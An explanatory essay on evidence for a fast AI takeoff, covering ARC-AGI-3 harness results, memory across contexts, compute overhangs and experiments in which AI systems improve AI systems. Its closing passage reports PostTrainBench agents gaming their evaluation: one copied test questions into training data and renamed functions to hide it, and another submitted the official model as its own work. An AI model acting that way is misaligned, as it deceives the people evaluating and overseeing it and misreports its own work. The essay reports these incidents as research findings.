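I think Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the harness too much credit, because the adapted version supplies no hints about the games and mostly stops the model's own work from being thrown away. A person who forgot every thought after each move would do badly too. The table suggests that by September the main obstacle was keeping what the model had worked out, rather than working it out. With the adapted harness and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

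Other harnesses contribute more. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything it has seen, and use the program to plan its moves. The team reports that it scored 99% on the public games without changing the model's weights, but the method reran games where it scored poorly with a stronger model and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Human designers supplied part of the learning method in these systems, so the scores show less about what the model would do alone. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, told The Decoder that different settings create "a potential parity issue" between companies, but he accepts them if the companies report settings and costs clearly.

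Training also makes the results harder to interpret. Since March, developers have had 25 public games to imitate, and they could generate thousands of similar ones and train models on them with reinforcement learning. The hidden games may also leak. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledged this risk for an earlier benchmark, because companies' systems had processed its semi-private tasks.

The competition for open systems is more informative here, since its agents run without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a rival entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model and a single graphics processor. None of that system's weights were trained on the test games, so it had to learn their rules as it played. But Frieder's project also used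 reinforcement learning on records of earlier play, and one of the selected entries ran on the resulting weights.

This is the pattern that Garg and colleagues found, on a much larger scale. The model learns each game in context, while training may have taught it how to learn games of this sort. Learning unfamiliar rules in context has now been shown at scale, but it is less clear how wide a range of things can be learned this way. ARC Prize points out that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has human-level general intelligence. Marcus, a long-standing sceptic, calls the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but says the key question is how robust the ability is. A model learning a new branch of biology, unlike one learning a game, couldn't restart and would rarely find out within seconds whether a guess was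 right.

Cost is a smaller obstacle to the scenario than this. If the 99.9% run covered all 55 semi-private games, it cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 per attempt for human testers. Although that is expensive for a puzzle, it would be a small price for learning a valuable skill.

### What survives when the context ends

A model that masters a game in one conversation starts the next no better at it than before, because its weights haven't changed. The context can also fill up within a single conversation. In OpenAI's test, it held 175,000 tokens. If each grid cell takes one token, that is enough for about 42 screens, fewer than a long game needs.

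The usual remedy is to write things down. Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and return to them when the context fills up. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a harness where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program for finding paths, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. Its skills accumulated, since each tool built on the last. Another copy of the model could use the files immediately, whereas people have never been able to pass on a skill that quickly.

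However, notes preserve only what a model can put into words or code. A chess master learns to spot promising moves by playing thousands of games, and reading the master's notebooks wouldn't teach someone else to do it. Notes also take up context whenever the model consults them, so a model that accumulates notes for years needs a good way to find the relevant ones.

Updating a model's weights could preserve skills that it would otherwise lose when its context ends. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) briefly trained a small language model on each puzzle's own examples before it answered. On the first ARC benchmark, the model was up to six times as accurate as with ordinary fine-tuning. But each update was used for only one puzzle, so the model didn't accumulate skills across puzzles. Keeping every update is harder,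 because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. A company can instead save the best results from its deployed models, or have them write training data, and use this material in the next training run. The gains then arrive with each new model rather than within hours.

Some participants in the debate over Soares's prediction think that solving this problem would itself cause a fast takeoff. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, and if language models could learn that way without limit, they might improve as quickly as AlphaZero did at board games. Others replied that companies already had crude versions of such learning, which would probably improve gradually, like most other techniques. Progress since then has fit the second view better so far. Retained reasoning, compaction and files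 each helped, and Frieder's title sums up his experience of combining many such improvements.

An agent that learns slowly but keeps most of what it learns would soon overtake a faster learner that forgets. Suppose an agent becomes 10% more productive over each day's work. If it loses that gain overnight, it is never more than 10% better than when the company deployed it. If it keeps a tenth of each day's gain, and the gains compound, it is 2.7 times as productive after 100 days.

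ARC-AGI-3 can't be used to measure what fraction of their learning agents keep from one game to the next, because the standard harness carries notes forward only within a game. The claim that a deployed system could keep accumulating skills across many fields for months, with no new training run, is therefore still speculative. A direct test would put an agent through several hundred unfamiliar games in a row, let it keep its files, and compare its later scores with those of a copy that started each game with no files. If the agent with files kept increasing its lead, especially if the advantage carried over to tasks other than games, that would be the first good evidence that in-context learning can drive a takeoff.

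## Compute overhang: how much spare computing power a new system could use

A model that learned a profession in a day would matter far more if its developer could run a million copies the next day. Whether the developer could do so depends on compute overhang. Forecasters use the term for three situations, which need separate grades because the evidence for them differs so much.

An algorithmic overhang exists when today's chips could support a far more capable AI if somebody found the right algorithm. A deployment overhang exists when companies' existing chips could run a vast number of copies of a new model. A pause overhang would build up if governments restricted the training of large models for several years while manufacturers kept making more and better chips.

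### New algorithms on old hardware

Chess provides the cleanest measurement of an algorithmic overhang. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how slow a computer could be and still match Kasparov with a modern program. Hippke used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and limited how many positions it could examine. Over 10,000 simulated matches against slower versions of itself and older programs, Stockfish needed about 68 million instructions per second to reach Kasparov's rating, slightly less than the 70 million an ordinary desktop from 1994 could manage.

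Better chess algorithms were equivalent to at most a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The hardware for superhuman chess was therefore on people's desks before anyone had the software to use it. This overhang is visible only when someone runs the finished program on an old machine. The software arrived in small steps over two decades, whereas a takeoff scenario requires the whole improvement to arrive at once.

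The gap also depended on the hardware, and it shrank on even older machines, which were too slow for any algorithm to help much. Leela Chess Zero, a program built on a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to play at the same level on a slow computer, and some old machines might not have been able to run it at all. The overhang for a new algorithm would likewise be smaller if the algorithm needed a kind of chip, or an amount of memory, that few companies had.

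Other fields have improved gradually, as chess did. In a 2013 review quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Katja Grace compared gains from algorithms with gains from hardware in several fields, including Go, physics simulation and optimisation. The gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large, and they tended to form "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years".

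### How often technologies jump

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, later looked for exceptions. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers counted a jump as large if it equalled at least a century of progress at the earlier rate, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure unmistakable. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Nuclear weapons, for example, equalled about 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive.

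Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress on average. Both figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI cases had a jump worth even ten years of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition accuracy when AlexNet, the neural network that began the deep learning boom, won a major competition in 2012, although only two years of earlier results were available for comparison.

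One of the ten events resembles an overhang. Aeroplanes became faster every year after 1903, but this made no difference to the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly 1,600 miles without stopping. When that happened in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled in a single flight, because 16 years of improvement counted all at once (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Computing power could similarly grow for years without helping with some task until one missing algorithm made it usable. The base rate suggests this is uncommon but doesn't rule it out.

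### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Better algorithms made the training of language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of this gain. They swapped components of a small transformer for older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (an earlier type of network) to transformers, together made training only 7.9 times as efficient at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

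Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, two changes that become more valuable as compute grows. Chinchilla scaling is a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data.

A little algebra explains why an algorithm's advantage can grow. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−a) under the old algorithm and as C^(−b) under the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. Then the factor by which the new algorithm reduces the compute needed to match the old one follows:

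saving ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

With a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, for example, the saving grows as C^0.2, so each hundredfold increase in compute makes it about 2.5 times as large.

In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from a factor of 7.9 to a factor of 29 as the target loss was lowered. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. At 2023 budgets, they attribute a factor of 352 to the switch to early transformers and a factor of 3.7 to Chinchilla scaling. The other changes they counted contribute a further factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and Chinchilla scaling, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale, make up 88% of that gain.

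These are long extrapolations. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, and the 2023 figure is for about 10^22. A small error in the measured slopes would change the result considerably. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* still calls the paper good evidence that such algorithms are very important.

If an algorithm's advantage grows with computing power, discovering it late could produce a larger sudden gain than discovering it early. The transformer arrived when computing budgets were modest, and its advantage grew as companies bought more chips. If nobody had thought of it until 2023, a single training run might have delivered a gain of several hundredfold. An equally good algorithm discovered today could be trained with a far larger budget than was available when the transformer arrived.

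However, algorithms of this kind are hard to recognise in small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, so its value became clear only as models grew. Josephson's team also tested three improvements that work at any scale and found that together they reduced compute by a factor of 3.5 on a small model. The survey gives factors of 10 to 50 or more for scale-dependent advances.

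A company can also have the opposite of a compute overhang, with more algorithmic discoveries than its chips can use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve an AI only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, AI researchers who made ten years of discoveries in a month would have to wait for more chips before most of those discoveries improved the AI.

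Much of the historical gain may come from better data rather than better model designs. Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the differences between their designs seem too small to explain such a large gain. Companies have also spent billions of dollars cleaning, buying and generating training data. They can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Gains from data probably arrive more gradually than gains from a new architecture, and training on another model's outputs requires a better model to copy from.

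Effective training compute is growing sixteenfold a year, so even a large leap equals only a short period of progress. A leap of 10 to 50 times equals 10 to 17 months, and a leap of 352 times equals about two years. Both are below the ten-year threshold for a moderate jump in the AI Impacts study. Such leaps could still matter a great deal near human level. Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than partial automation, and a fiftyfold leap would cover 1.7 of them.

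Large gains from better algorithms on existing hardware get the top grade, "shown at scale". DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A single discovery worth a hundredfold or more at frontier scale is only modelled, because the estimate extrapolates from small networks. A discovery that takes AI from human level to far beyond it in one step is speculative. The hundredfold claim would move up a grade if a company used one new idea to train a model as good as its best one with a hundredth of the compute.

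### Twenty million researchers

The calculation of a deployment overhang given at the start, which produced 100 million copies, began with guesses about an AI that didn't exist. Chan and colleagues start from what current chips can do:

number of researchers = tokens per day / tokens per researcher-day = 10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

The estimate divides roughly how much text OpenAI's inference chips could generate each day by the average amount that models wrote during attempts of up to eight hours at AI research tasks. The result is 20 million researchers, while frontier companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

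The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which tried several ways of defining a day's work. It estimated that GPT-5 generated 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens, which would make it equivalent to 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides the chips' computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000 workers.

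Even 100,000 copies would be ten times the total staff of the frontier AI companies, which Epoch AI estimated at around 10,000. So a company could almost certainly run a very large number of copies. Whether they would amount to millions of expert researchers depends on what each copy costs to run, how well the copies can divide up the work, and what else the company needs its chips for.

Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level AI would need about as much compute to run as today's systems. It could easily need more, because developers often improve a model by making it larger or letting it reason for longer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues note in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. If the first expert-level AI needed 100 times as much compute for a day's work, the same chips would run 200,000 researchers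 instead of 20 million.

That number would then rise quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. The estimate is based on the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on the test. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold drop. *The Price of Progress* estimates a slower typical decline of five- to tenfold a year.

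If costs fell thirteenfold a year, a hundredfold cost disadvantage would take almost two years to disappear. An expensive first model would therefore only delay a huge AI workforce, but the delay would be longer than a fast takeoff is supposed to last.

Prices are also an imperfect guide to how many copies a fixed stock of chips can run. They fall when chips become cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, neither of which makes a given chip faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that AI prices fell six times as fast as the price of compute, so cheaper chips can explain only a small part of the decline. A bigger concern is that these are prices for reaching a given benchmark score, and a small, cheap model can match an older one on exam questions without being as good at running a long research project.

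The gain from dividing up the work is harder to assess. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some problems have to be solved in sequence. Suppose a company with 2,000 researchers gains 20 million more, making its workforce about 10,000 times as large. Research speeds up a hundredfold if output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, but only tenfold if it grows with the fourth root. No company has ever increased its research staff on this scale, so nobody knows which is closer, or whether adding researchers would stop speeding up research well before their number reached 20 million.

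The estimate also assumes that all of a company's inference capacity goes to research. Epoch AI estimates that about 44% of OpenAI's compute went to running models, much of it for paying customers, while the rest went to training and experiments. OpenAI would have to shut down ChatGPT to use all its inference chips for research. A tenth of those chips would still run 2 million automated researchers on the central estimate, though the researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

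Companies have shown that they can generate trillions of tokens a day. The estimate that this would equal a workforce of millions of expert researchers comes from a model whose inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer a hundredfold. The claim that research would speed up in proportion to the number of researchers is speculative. Companies could test it cheaply by giving the same research problem to groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of a current model and comparing how far each group gets in a week.

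### Chips that build up during a pause

Opponents of a halt to AI development often say it would make later progress more dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarizes their argument that a ban on large training runs might slightly slow the search for better algorithms but wouldn't stop chips from improving, so companies could leap ahead once it ended. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that capabilities might jump "almost overnight", with a bigger jump after a longer pause. Governments that foresaw this might be afraid to end the pause.

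*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that people who make this argument often leave their conclusion unclear. They may mean that a pause would do more harm than good, or only that it would help less than one might expect. If companies made up two years of progress soon after a three-year pause, for example, the pause would still have delayed AI by about a year. To show that the pause did more harm than good, a critic would have to show that the burst of progress was more dangerous than the extra time was useful.

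A commenter on the same post estimated that a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute after three years, assuming three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. AI chips have actually improved much more slowly. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 from 2016. Over roughly nine years, cost-effectiveness therefore grew about 1.5 times a year, or a little over three times every three years.

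Growth in training compute has come more from higher spending than from better chips. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026), while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. If available compute kept growing fivefold a year during a three-year pause, companies could then start a training run 125 times as large as the last one. But some of the past growth came from longer training runs, and companies can't store up training time during a pause. A company that isn't allowed to train larger models also has less reason to keep increasing its budget as quickly, unless demand for existing models justifies it.

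AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* reduces the question to two conditions. First, the restriction has to end suddenly or companies have to evade it. Second, progress has to be able to return to roughly where it would have been without the restriction. A government could prevent a sudden end by raising the limit in steps. On the second condition, *Cruxes for overhang* distinguishes between companies catching up with the old trend and progress merely resuming at its old rate. It predicts something in between, but where is uncertain. The findings on scale-dependent algorithms suggest that companies would not fully catch up, because researchers would have had no large training runs in which to discover and test such algorithms. Even a company with plenty of chips would need months to train its next model, so "overnight" is an exaggeration.

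Nobody has tried such a pause, and *Cruxes for overhang* expresses doubt that history contains a good analogue. Warships are one candidate, since treaties restricted naval building between the world wars. A discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* includes data on many countries' naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011. The data seem to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. The American case is ambiguous, because the approach of another world war would have caused a burst of shipbuilding anyway. Improvement in chips has been demonstrated at scale, but the claim that a pause would lead to a dangerous leap is speculative.

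### The shortage of 2026

AI companies were short of chips in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand still exceeded supply in November, and that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Fortune, Anthropic blamed its operating loss that quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The idea of spare computing power seems odd when companies are paying extra to rent more.

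An algorithmic overhang doesn't require idle chips, though. An algorithm that halves the computation for a task is just as useful on a chip that is busy all day, and a company that can't buy more hardware has more reason to look for such an algorithm. A chip shortage would mostly affect testing, because a large training run for an unproven idea would take chips away from customers or from the next planned model.

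A chip shortage would limit the number of copies in a deployment overhang much less than a lack of useful work for them would. Every AI researcher would displace some other use of the chips, which could slow the change, especially if the company relied on its customers to pay for the chips. But at $10 per million tokens, the rate in Epoch AI's calculation, the 500,000 tokens in a researcher-day cost $5. A company that could get a day of expert research for computing power it would otherwise sell for $5 would soon move chips to research. Even at 100 times the cost, $500 a day would be cheap for a leading AI researcher.

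The commenter who predicted a 64-fold gain also argued that a shortage makes a leap after a pause more likely. The number of chips could plausibly keep growing during a pause, because unmet demand would keep the factories busy even if nobody could train a larger model. But the new chips would go to customers as they were made. When the pause ended, a company would have to take many of them back from customers before it could start a much larger training run, and those with long contracts could make it wait.

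## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems

Millions of automated researchers would cause a fast takeoff only if they produced better AI systems, which then did better research. People have already built small versions of this loop. The experiments differ in what the AI system can change: how it plays a game, the software around it, its training data and weights, the code that trains AI, or another model.

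| System | What it changes | What judges a change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Its play at Go | Who wins the game | The learning method |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The software around a language model | Scores on programming tasks | The language model |
| SEAL | A model's training data and weights | Answers to test questions | The rule for updating the weights |
| AlphaEvolve | Code, including code that trains AI | An automatic test, such as running time | The models that propose changes |
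| Agents on PostTrainBench | A smaller model | Benchmark scores | The agent |

The trend of the gains matters as much as their total. Suppose a loop's first round adds 10 points to a system's score, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The loop will never add more than 20 points. Progress accelerates only if the gains grow from round to round or the rounds get shorter.

### Self-play

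AlphaGo Zero started by playing Go at random and learned only from games against itself. DeepMind's paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), describes a network that estimates which moves are promising and which side is likely to win. Before each move, the program used these estimates to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

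A new version of the network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. Over three days, the program played 4.9 million games and produced about 700 candidate networks. After 36 hours it had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days became even stronger, but in both runs the rating rose steeply at first and then much more slowly.

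Go suits a long self-improvement loop because a computer can play a whole game quickly and the rules determine who won. The program got better at producing Go training data, so in a narrow sense it improved its own ability to improve. But its learning method never changed, and nothing it learned would help it design another AI.

### Rewriting the scaffold

The Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system combines a language model, whose weights stay fixed, with a scaffold, another word for a harness. It starts with one simple coding agent and repeats three steps:

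1. It picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent tries a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it tried on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. The new agent could view part of a file instead of the whole file, and could make several attempts at a task and choose the best. It did about as well as the best human-designed, open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked.

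Picking the best of many agents exaggerates the gain, because some agents score well by luck. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks the search used. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain almost a third smaller.

In one version of the experiment, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never used their new abilities in the next round. Scores rose at first, but the gains quickly tapered off. The full system did better, which suggests that better coding agents were also better at improving coding agents. This is the result that matters most for a takeoff, but Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have kept producing gains.

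The improved scaffold also helped models that the search had not used, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. But a scaffold can only draw on abilities that the model already has. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI progress raised SWE-bench scores from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years, a much larger gain than the Darwin Gödel Machine made with a fixed model.

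Later systems search in other ways. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to build on by scoring their whole lineages, since a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

### Updating the weights

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own study notes. Their method, SEAL, prompts the model to list the implications of a short passage. Brief fine-tuning on these notes changes the model's weights, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write notes like those that led to the best answers.

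| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after two rounds of reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

The 7-billion-weight model learned to write slightly more useful notes than GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Almost half of the 13.5-point gain came from having notes at all. Learning to write better notes added the other 7.3 points, with little further improvement after the second round. When the model had to learn 200 passages in a single training run, better notes added only 2.8 points.

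Zweiger and colleagues also had a smaller model choose its own training settings for puzzles from the first ARC benchmark. The share of its choices that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%. The test covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. Settings chosen by people solved all eight.

SEAL's updates last, unlike what a model learns from a prompt, but they interfere with one another. As the model learned more passages in sequence, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse. SEAL therefore doesn't solve the problem of accumulating skills over months of use.

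People also designed most of SEAL's self-improvement loop. The model can only choose training data and settings, which a fixed procedure turns into new weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a system could in principle improve itself with any program it can write, including one that rebuilds its scaffold.

### Speeding up the code that trains AI

A system could also improve AI indirectly, by making training cheaper. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that prompts Gemini models to propose changes to a program, then runs each new version and records its score. Later prompts include successful earlier versions, so improvements build on one another. For example, the system made 15 changes to develop one program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices.

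Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel (a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip) in the software that trains Gemini. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. This implies that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would have saved no more than that.

A 1% cut in training time saves less than a day in a three-month run, and it would take 69 such cuts in a row to halve the training time. The saving in labour was larger, since a few days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for running models by 32% and found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

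AlphaEvolve works better with better language models, so in principle each improvement to Gemini's training could help AlphaEvolve find the next one. But Novikov and colleagues report only one such improvement, and no second round in which the resulting model found further savings.

The gains can be far larger when experts have not already spent years improving the code. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times as fast.

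Anthropic warns that the factor of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was and should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. In less than a year, the models went from doing slightly worse than a person working for an afternoon to doing far better. But the test measures how well each new model makes a single improvement, not whether its faster code leads to a better successor.

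### Training another model

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which has learned to predict text but doesn't reliably follow instructions, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work alone. Each agent received one of four small base models, one of seven target benchmarks, internet access and up to ten hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip.

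The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions that human teams had trained averaged 51.1%. The gain overstates the agent's achievement, because base models often fail only by giving answers in the wrong format. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the average to 18.1% without any training.

| Benchmark | Base model with examples in its prompt | After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official version |
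|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School maths | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Programming | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Competition maths | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |

Only function calling improved greatly. Scores on the two benchmarks missing from the table, which cover writing and health advice, hardly changed. The comparison slightly favours the base models, because the trained models had to answer most benchmarks without examples.

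Agents sometimes beat the experts at function calling. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 that scored 89%, compared with 67% for the official version. Google had trained its version for a wide range of uses, though, while the agent only had to improve function calling.

The agents have improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, scored 17.1%. The best score in a later version of *PostTrainBench* is 27.9%. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reported results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol raised that model's average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, which closed 79% of the gap to the official version. Claude Opus 4.6 had closed 36% of the gap across all four models. The GPT-5.6 agent's gains were also broader. On school maths, for example, the model it trained scored 75%, compared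 with 82% for the official version.

Gains tend to shrink during a single attempt. Agents reached 10% to 12% after an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, although GPT-5.1 Codex Max continued to improve for the full ten. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, the agents often stopped before the tenth hour. All of them relied mainly on a familiar method, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning.

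The progress from 9.9% to 36.5% came from AI companies building better agents, not from a feedback loop within the experiment. Each agent trained a small model and then stopped. Nobody used the improved model as the next agent, and with 4 billion weights it would probably have been useless in that role.

### Whole research projects

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents based on Claude proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared their findings with one another. They worked on a problem in AI safety, which is how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that they recovered:

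share recovered = (result − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. For example, if the weak supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling was 80%, a strong model that recovered 97% of the gap would score 79.4%, and one that recovered 23% would score 64.6%.

The agents recovered 97% of the gap in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The result shows that a company can buy useful research with compute, which the idea of a huge automated workforce depends on. It doesn't show that agents do better research per hour than people, because the agents had ten times as many hours if the researchers each worked a 40-hour week.

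The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This weakens the result as evidence for a takeoff, because a self-improvement loop needs discoveries that work on the next frontier model. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

Anthropic has tested part of the judgement needed to choose a research direction. It collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

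The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, proposes research ideas, writes and runs the code for its experiments, and writes a paper describing the results. *Nature* published an account of it in March 2026. Its developers had submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' permission, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and the successful paper reported that an idea had not worked. Nobody used the paper's findings to improve the AI Scientist, so this was not self-improvement.

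### Why loops stall

Every loop needs a way to tell better versions from worse ones. Automatic checks do this in mathematics and programming, and Chan and colleagues note that AI research offers similar feedback, because an agent can quickly test a change and measure the effect. Biology often requires slower and more expensive experiments. Novikov and colleagues describe automatic evaluation as both AlphaEvolve's main advantage and its limit, since the system can't work on problems that need manual experiments.

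A model can grade its own work, but Zweiger and colleagues point out that its ability to judge then limits how far it can improve. SEAL avoids this limit by using passages that come with questions and correct answers, so it can't learn in the same way from text without them. The researchers suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

Automatic scoring also gives agents an incentive to cheat. Rank and colleagues told agents not to train on test questions and used a language model to check for violations. In one set of runs, the checker flagged 23 violations by five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the best-performing agent, had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. It copied test questions into its training data and, in one case, renamed functions in a way that hid the copying. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed to train its model and submitted the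 official version instead.

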